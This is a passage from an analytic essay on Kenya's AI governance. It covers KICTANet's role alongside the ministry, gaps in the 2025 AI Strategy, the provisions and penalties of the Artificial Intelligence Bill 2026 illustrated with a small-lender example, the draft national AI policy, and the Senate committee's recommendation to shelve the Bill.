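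The measures she named also concerned participation. The forum was part of a week-long African summit that KICTANet was hosting, and she wanted the summit to produce recommendations for harmonising technology policy across the continent. The programme included a children's forum, a discussion between young people and the data protection commissioner's office, a roundtable on gig work and a policy hackathon. She proposed no rule specific to AI, such as a right to an explanation or a ban on a particular use, though an opening address is not the usual place for such detail. Even a policy made after wide consultation can leave a rejected loan applicant with no remedy, and Gichohi's 2024 list is more useful on that problem than the speech.

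An unsigned personal blog, *Kenya Internet Governance Forum 2025* (2025), credits Githaiga with a sharper statement at the same event, that civil society's role includes "speaking truth to power". The blog is a weak source, and the phrase is not in KICTANet's published text of the speech. The accompanying examples, campaigns against expiring data bundles and for community networks, do not concern AI.

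### Is there enough in the strategy to act on?

Charles Mungai, who runs digital media at the state broadcaster KBC and studied applied AI in South Korea, called the strategy "bold and welcome" but complained in *Kenya's AI Strategy* that it still lacked the budgets, timelines and clear lines of responsibility needed to carry it out. He proposed a national AI council with milestones, a domestic investment fund and tax breaks for AI startups. He also asked for a sandbox, which the ministry had already planned.

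The strategy's tables mostly support him. They have columns for objectives, projects, outcomes and measures of progress, but none for cost, deadline or responsible agency. Some infrastructure projects have a number or a date, but nothing under governance or ethics does. The strategy would measure progress on AI law by the number of laws "reviewed and enacted", but it sets no target, so one minor amendment would count as progress.

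A speaker quoted in Strathmore University's *The Role of Universities in Shaping Kenya's National AI Strategy* said that the government had since set up a National AI Implementation Committee and started pilots in agriculture and health. If so, someone is now in charge of carrying out the plan, but questions about money and timing remain.

Mungai also wanted Kenya to turn ethics into "robust regulation and funding, not just words", and gave predatory loan apps as an example of the harm people already face. Against Gichohi's list, the strategy does fairly well on audits and complaints but badly on penalties, which its governance and ethics projects omit. Only a law can create enforceable rights, so it is a little unfair to blame the strategy for not doing so. A better criticism is that the ministry put off the law without saying for how long. The problem remained in August 2026, when CIPESA,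 a regional internet policy group, asked for stronger protection of fundamental rights in the draft AI policy that follows from the strategy, as Kambua (2026) reported in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*.

Muchiri objected that the drafters treated local communities as sources of data, testers and passive consumers, when communities also create and look after knowledge. The planned health chatbot, for example, cannot work without local languages, and the speakers of those languages would have to adapt it before it was useful to them. But the strategy relies on intellectual property law and leaves out the customary rules by which communities govern shared knowledge. Muchiri noted that exclusive rights over one compilation of African languages had already restricted further research.

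The strategy's principles include "participation and co-creation", but remarks at the launch suggest that Muchiri's criticism had some merit. Mujesia reports in *Kenya's Roadmap to AI Leadership* that John Kiarie, the MP who had promised an "overarching law" a year earlier, described plans for 1,450 digital hubs where Kenyans could contribute data and take part in AI development. Kiarie did not explain who would control the data afterwards.

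### KICTANet as partner and critic

An organisation that helps a ministry run a process has something to lose by attacking the result, because it may want to be invited back and the criticism can sound like criticism of its own work. KICTANet was in this position by March 2025. It had co-organised the January workshop, and Mujesia had written afterwards that KICTANet "continues to shape Kenya's AI strategy". KICTANet and the strategy also had backers in common. GIZ helped to run the drafting, and the strategy's acknowledgements include the British foreign office. Both GIZ and the British government sponsored KICTANet's forum in May 2025.

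KICTANet's report of the launch fits this worry. Mujesia called the strategy "a bold step" and the start of "an exciting journey", and wrote that KICTANet's presence showed the importance of public and private bodies working together. The only warning in her article is Kiarie's, about misinformation and deepfakes. The article does not discuss the six-day consultation, the missing budget or the undated AI law, although Githaiga had written about short consultations four years earlier.

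However, KICTANet criticised a different government draft a month later. *KICTANet Pushes for Changes to Kenya's Draft Cybersecurity Strategy* (Sama, 2025) reports that it submitted a memorandum on the national cybersecurity strategy on 25 April 2025. KICTANet told its mailing list that the draft relied too much on criminal penalties, left governance fragmented and lacked policies for emerging technologies. This public criticism makes it unlikely that KICTANet had gone quiet to please the state.

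The comparison is imperfect. The cybersecurity memorandum went to the National Computer and Cybercrimes Coordination Committee, not to the ministry that had co-hosted the AI workshop. It also addressed a draft that criticism could still change, while the launch report covered a finished document. KICTANet may simply have liked the AI Strategy, which gave it much of what its 2024 brief had asked for. Its comments on the January draft would be much better evidence, because they would show what it was willing to tell the ministry about AI while the two were working together.

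## The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 and the draft national AI policy

KICTANet kept working with the ministry on AI after the Strategy's launch. By January 2026 it was helping to run the drafting of a national AI policy, which the Strategy had put ahead of any AI law. Senator Karen Nyamu published the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, a month later, while the policy was still being drafted.

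### KICTANet's role in the policy

In June 2025, KICTANet signed a memorandum of understanding with two technology companies, MindHYVE.ai and DV8 Infosystems. According to HapaKenya's *KICTANet, MindHYVE.ai & DV8 Infosystems to develop Kenya's AI policy* (2025), the three agreed to refine the AI Strategy and to give the government a policy framework ready for publication. Githaiga called the agreement "a pivotal moment in our national journey toward responsible AI" and spoke of "the urgency of getting it right". Bill Faruki, MindHYVE.ai's chief executive, said they were building "a national protocol for intelligence itself".

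A company that develops AI has a stake in how a country regulates it, so it is an awkward choice to help write national policy. But the agreement may have had little effect. HapaKenya does not list the ministry as a party to it, and early press reports on the official drafting process mention neither company.

The ministry opened that process in November 2025 with a workshop in Nairobi, in partnership with KICTANet and UK International Development, the British aid programme. TechAfrica News' *Kenya Launches Inception Workshop to Develop National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2025) lists Ali Hussein, KICTANet's chair, among the attendees. Participants split into groups on ethics, data governance, innovation and regulation to suggest material for the main chapters. A committee of experts from government, universities, civil society and startups then took on the drafting.

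iAfrica described KICTANet as the "lead implementing partner" and reported that Britain was paying for the process. The committee planned roundtables in February, substantial drafts by March and a final policy by June 2026, a date that Chepkorir (2026), in *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*, also gave. Githaiga said that collaboration and public participation would be essential if the policy was to reflect the voices of Kenyans. iAfrica does not report what she wanted the policy to require.

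### What the Bill would do

The Bill's central proposal is an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), a summary with no legal status, the Office could inspect premises, demand information, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. The Public Service Commission would interview candidates for Commissioner and send three names to the president, whose choice would need Parliament's approval. The Commissioner could serve two five-year terms.

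The Office is supposed to be independent, but the president could remove the Commissioner for misconduct or incompetence on the cabinet secretary's recommendation. The Act would also apply to public bodies, so the Commissioner could have to investigate software used by the cabinet secretary's own ministry.

An advisory committee would meet at least four times a year. Its members would come from the ministry, the data protection commissioner's office, the science commission NACOSTI, the county governors' council and civil society, along with two experts in AI ethics and human rights. The Commissioner would chair the committee and recommend the two experts, so it might be reluctant to challenge the Commissioner. AI companies and trade unions would have no reserved seats.

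The Commissioner would sort AI systems into four classes:

- **Unacceptable risk:** systems that pose severe threats. Using one would be an offence, except where regulations allowed it.
- **High risk:** systems in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration.
- **Limited risk:** systems with moderate risks.
- **Minimal risk:** systems with negligible risks.

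The Parliament of Kenya digest gives no examples of an unacceptable system, and it leaves the detailed criteria for all four classes to later regulations. The high-risk class is very broad. It includes agriculture, so even the two graduates' maize disease app would probably be high-risk.

### How it would affect a small lender

Suppose a company with eight employees lends small sums through a phone app. It has bought a model that scores applicants on their repayment history and mobile money records, and the app turns down anyone with a low score.

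Finance is a listed sector, so the model would probably count as high-risk. Before using it, the lender would have to assess its risks and its effect on human rights, then deal with any problems it found. For example, the lender might check whether the model rejects women more often than men with similar repayment records. It would also have to protect the system from attack and be able to explain how the model reaches its scores.

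Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide, adds that the lender would have to keep records of training data, inputs, outputs and performance for at least five years. That could be difficult because the firm that sold the model may not want to share its training data. The Bill puts these duties on both the provider of a system and the business that deploys it, but the digest does not explain how they would divide the work.

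The lender would have to tell applicants the system's purpose, how much of the decision was automated and what the lender had done about bias. A qualified person would need the power to override the model in critical decisions. The lender might get around the Data Protection Act by having a clerk approve the model's decisions, but the Bill would still require an assessment. Rejected applicants could complain to the Commissioner, who would also list the model in a public register.

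Monyango argued in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that institutions, not algorithms, must remain accountable for such decisions. The Bill mostly achieves this for the lender, which could not avoid its duties by blaming the software.

The penalties are much less well designed. These are the maximums the lender would face:

| Offence | Fine (shillings) | Prison |
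|---|---|---|
| Using the model without a risk assessment | 5 million | 2 years |
| Failing to assess the effect on its staff's jobs | 5 million | 2 years |
| Failing to make the required disclosures | 1 million | 6 months |
| Breaking ethical guidelines and discriminating as a result | 1 million | 6 months |

A court could impose both a fine and a prison term. Directors who knew of an offence and did not take proper care to prevent it would also be guilty. The maximum fine for a lender whose model discriminated against applicants could be a fifth of that for a lender that skipped a workforce assessment. A lender could first test its model in a regulatory sandbox, but breaking the sandbox's conditions would also carry the higher penalty.

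### Did the Bill come too soon?

Supporters of the Bill wanted it to fill gaps in existing laws, including the Data Protection Act and the Science, Technology and Innovation Act (Nyarangi, 2026, *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*).

Many of the objections were about timing. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University, called Kenya's earlier preference for non-binding rules "arguably appropriate" while AI was still changing, in *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*. In *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, Gichana (2026) said other countries were converging on flexible principles and that Nyamu had chosen a stricter approach. But the European Union, China and South Korea all have binding AI rules, so the global trend is less clear than Gichana suggests.

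Critics also complained that Kenya had borrowed rules from much richer places. Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* found that the Bill was partly modelled on the EU's AI Act and raised concerns about its scope, certainty and proportionality. An opinion article in The Standard, *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it*, warned that a student launching a small project could face rules meant for "billion-dollar tech companies". This is somewhat exaggerated, since a harmless student project should fall into the lowest class, but the student would still have to disclose how the system works because those duties would apply to every class.

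In *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (2026), Liz Orembo, a research fellow at Research ICT Africa, criticised the Bill for copying the EU's risk classes without the penalties that go with them. The EU reserves its highest fines for banned practices, relies on administrative penalties and caps fines at a lower level for small firms. Under the Kenyan Bill, using a banned surveillance system carries the same maximum sentence as sharing a deepfake without consent.

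Her main worry was the Bill's effect on satire. The EU's Act has lighter labelling rules for obviously satirical deepfakes, but Kenya's Bill has no exemption for them. She describes the deepfake offence as covering content intended to deceive, defame or incite violence. The Parliament of Kenya digest describes a broader offence of using a person's likeness without consent where the result is likely to cause harm or misinformation, whatever the maker intended. A cartoonist could more easily commit that broader offence by accident.

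The fear is reasonable given how Kenya has used its existing laws. Orembo recounts that prosecutors charged a university student in 2024 over an AI-generated image of a presidential coffin, and that he was acquitted only in early 2026. BAKE's *Why Kenya's creative & non-profit sectors are sounding the alarm* reports that content creators and non-profits had similar concerns and said regulation must not become a tool for censorship.

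Orembo also argued that the Bill should not overtake the policy process led by the ministry and KICTANet. She appears to be the Elizabeth Orembo who chaired the Africa Tech Policy Summit, according to CIO Africa. APC lists the summit as a KICTANet event. Her article came out on 22 May, the day after the summit was due to end. It carries a note that the views are hers alone, so it is not evidence of KICTANet's position.

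Neither KICTANet nor Githaiga appears to have taken a public position on the Bill. At the summit's main forum, organisers showed deepfakes of Barack Obama and Kamala Harris addressing Kenyan technology leaders. Githaiga called the demonstration "a stark, entertaining, and highly necessary lesson", but CIO Africa does not connect her remark to the Bill's deepfake offence.

### The case for stronger protection

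Other critics thought the Bill protected people too little. Amnesty International Kenya's *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum* (2026), written with the Watoto Watch Network and dated 5 May, objected to the "complete absence" of provisions protecting children from AI-specific harms. The omission is serious because the digest lists use by minors among the concerns that led to the Bill. A general duty to assess human rights might catch some risks to children, but it covers only high-risk systems. A companion chatbot aimed at teenagers might not qualify as high-risk, since it does not clearly belong to any of the listed sectors.

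The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill Must Put Workers at the Centre* welcomed the Bill as a bold step but argued that it should do more for workers. The Bill requires companies to plan retraining where AI affects jobs. However, the offence in the digest is failing to carry out the assessment, so an employer could assess the job losses properly and then do little about them without committing that offence.

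The health informatics association HELINA sent the Senate a memorandum based on a survey of 22 health professionals (HELINA, *Kenya's Health Sector Calls for Smarter AI Regulation*, 2026). A survey this small can point to practical problems but cannot show what the health sector as a whole thinks. In the University of Nairobi briefing paper *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, Latif (2026) suggested that the Bill deals with harm to individuals but overlooks AI's effects on Kenya as a whole.

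A court case that began before the Bill was published posed the strongest challenge to waiting. iAfrica reported that the High Court issued an order on 6 February 2026 in response to an urgent petition. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI already threatened fundamental rights, including privacy and equality.

If they are right, the maturity of Kenya's AI industry matters much less. The small lender's applicants have the same constitutional rights however many AI startups Kenya has, and a model can reject them unfairly today. People who want to wait can reply that the Data Protection Act already covers much of this, but the Act does not make the lender test its model for bias before using it, and many applicants will never find out they were treated unfairly.

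The petition is a weaker argument for Nyamu's Bill in particular. Parliament could require assessments of high-risk systems without introducing prison terms for small firms or creating a broad deepfake offence. An order on an urgent petition also does not necessarily mean the judge accepted the petitioners' case, since courts often issue such orders to set a timetable or preserve the situation until a full hearing.

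### The draft policy of July 2026

The ministry published its draft policy after the June target. It took comments from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*. The 15-day period was more than twice as long as the one for the AI Strategy but shorter than the 21 days Githaiga and her co-authors had recommended. KICTANet was the ministry's main partner in the process, but the ministry issued the notice and may have set the dates alone.

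The Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy presented the draft as "a coherent national framework" in its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Khusoko reports that, besides AI, the draft may cover blockchain, robotics and quantum computing if they meet at least two of four tests: they evolve rapidly, could combine with other technologies, expose gaps in existing law or pose unresolved risks.

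The draft policy would govern AI differently from the Bill. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes a national steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat in the ministry and technical working groups, and says regulators and counties would do much of the work. So the lender might deal mainly with its financial regulator under the policy, but with the AI Commissioner under the Bill. The draft also has a roadmap for reforming existing laws, according to the lawyers Issaias and Khaoma in *Kenya's AI Governance Framework Continues to Take Shape*.

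A statutory council has to be created by law, so the ministry was proposing new AI legislation while the Senate already had a bill that would create a different body. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, wrote that month that the government was relying on a dedicated bill and tighter cybercrime law. If Parliament passed both proposals without reconciling them, Kenya could end up with a commissioner and a council with overlapping jobs.

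CIPESA raised this problem in its August submission, noting that Kenya was developing a strategy, a bill and a policy at the same time, according to CADE's *CIPESA calls for stronger safeguards in Kenya's draft AI policy*. It asked for the draft policy to fit existing legislation and for stronger oversight, transparency and public participation. Kambua reports that CIPESA also asked for closer alignment with regional and international AI frameworks, so it did not share the view that foreign models were the problem.

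### The Senate committee's recommendation

The Senate's ICT committee should have reported on the Bill by 2 May 2026, 30 days after its first reading, but it was still taking comments in early May. In October it opposed the Bill. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the committee found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector. The committee feared that large fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would together drive local developers out of the market.

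Ngugi thought the concern was fair, because many Kenyan AI startups adapt free software on low profit margins and cannot afford legal teams. The eight-person lender would have the same difficulty. He also said the Bill includes fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither appears in Parliament's digest.

Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that the committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with the Bill and to leave AI legislation until there was a national policy. The committee could have responded to the harsh penalties by proposing smaller fines or lighter duties for small firms, but it recommended shelving the Bill because it wanted the policy to come first. KICTANet was helping to produce that policy, but this does not show that it asked the committee to shelve the Bill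 or influenced the decision.

A committee's recommendation does not defeat a bill, because the Senate itself has to decide. In August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) listed the Bill as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote. The Bill has therefore stalled without being formally defeated, and the policy the committee wants to wait for is already months late.
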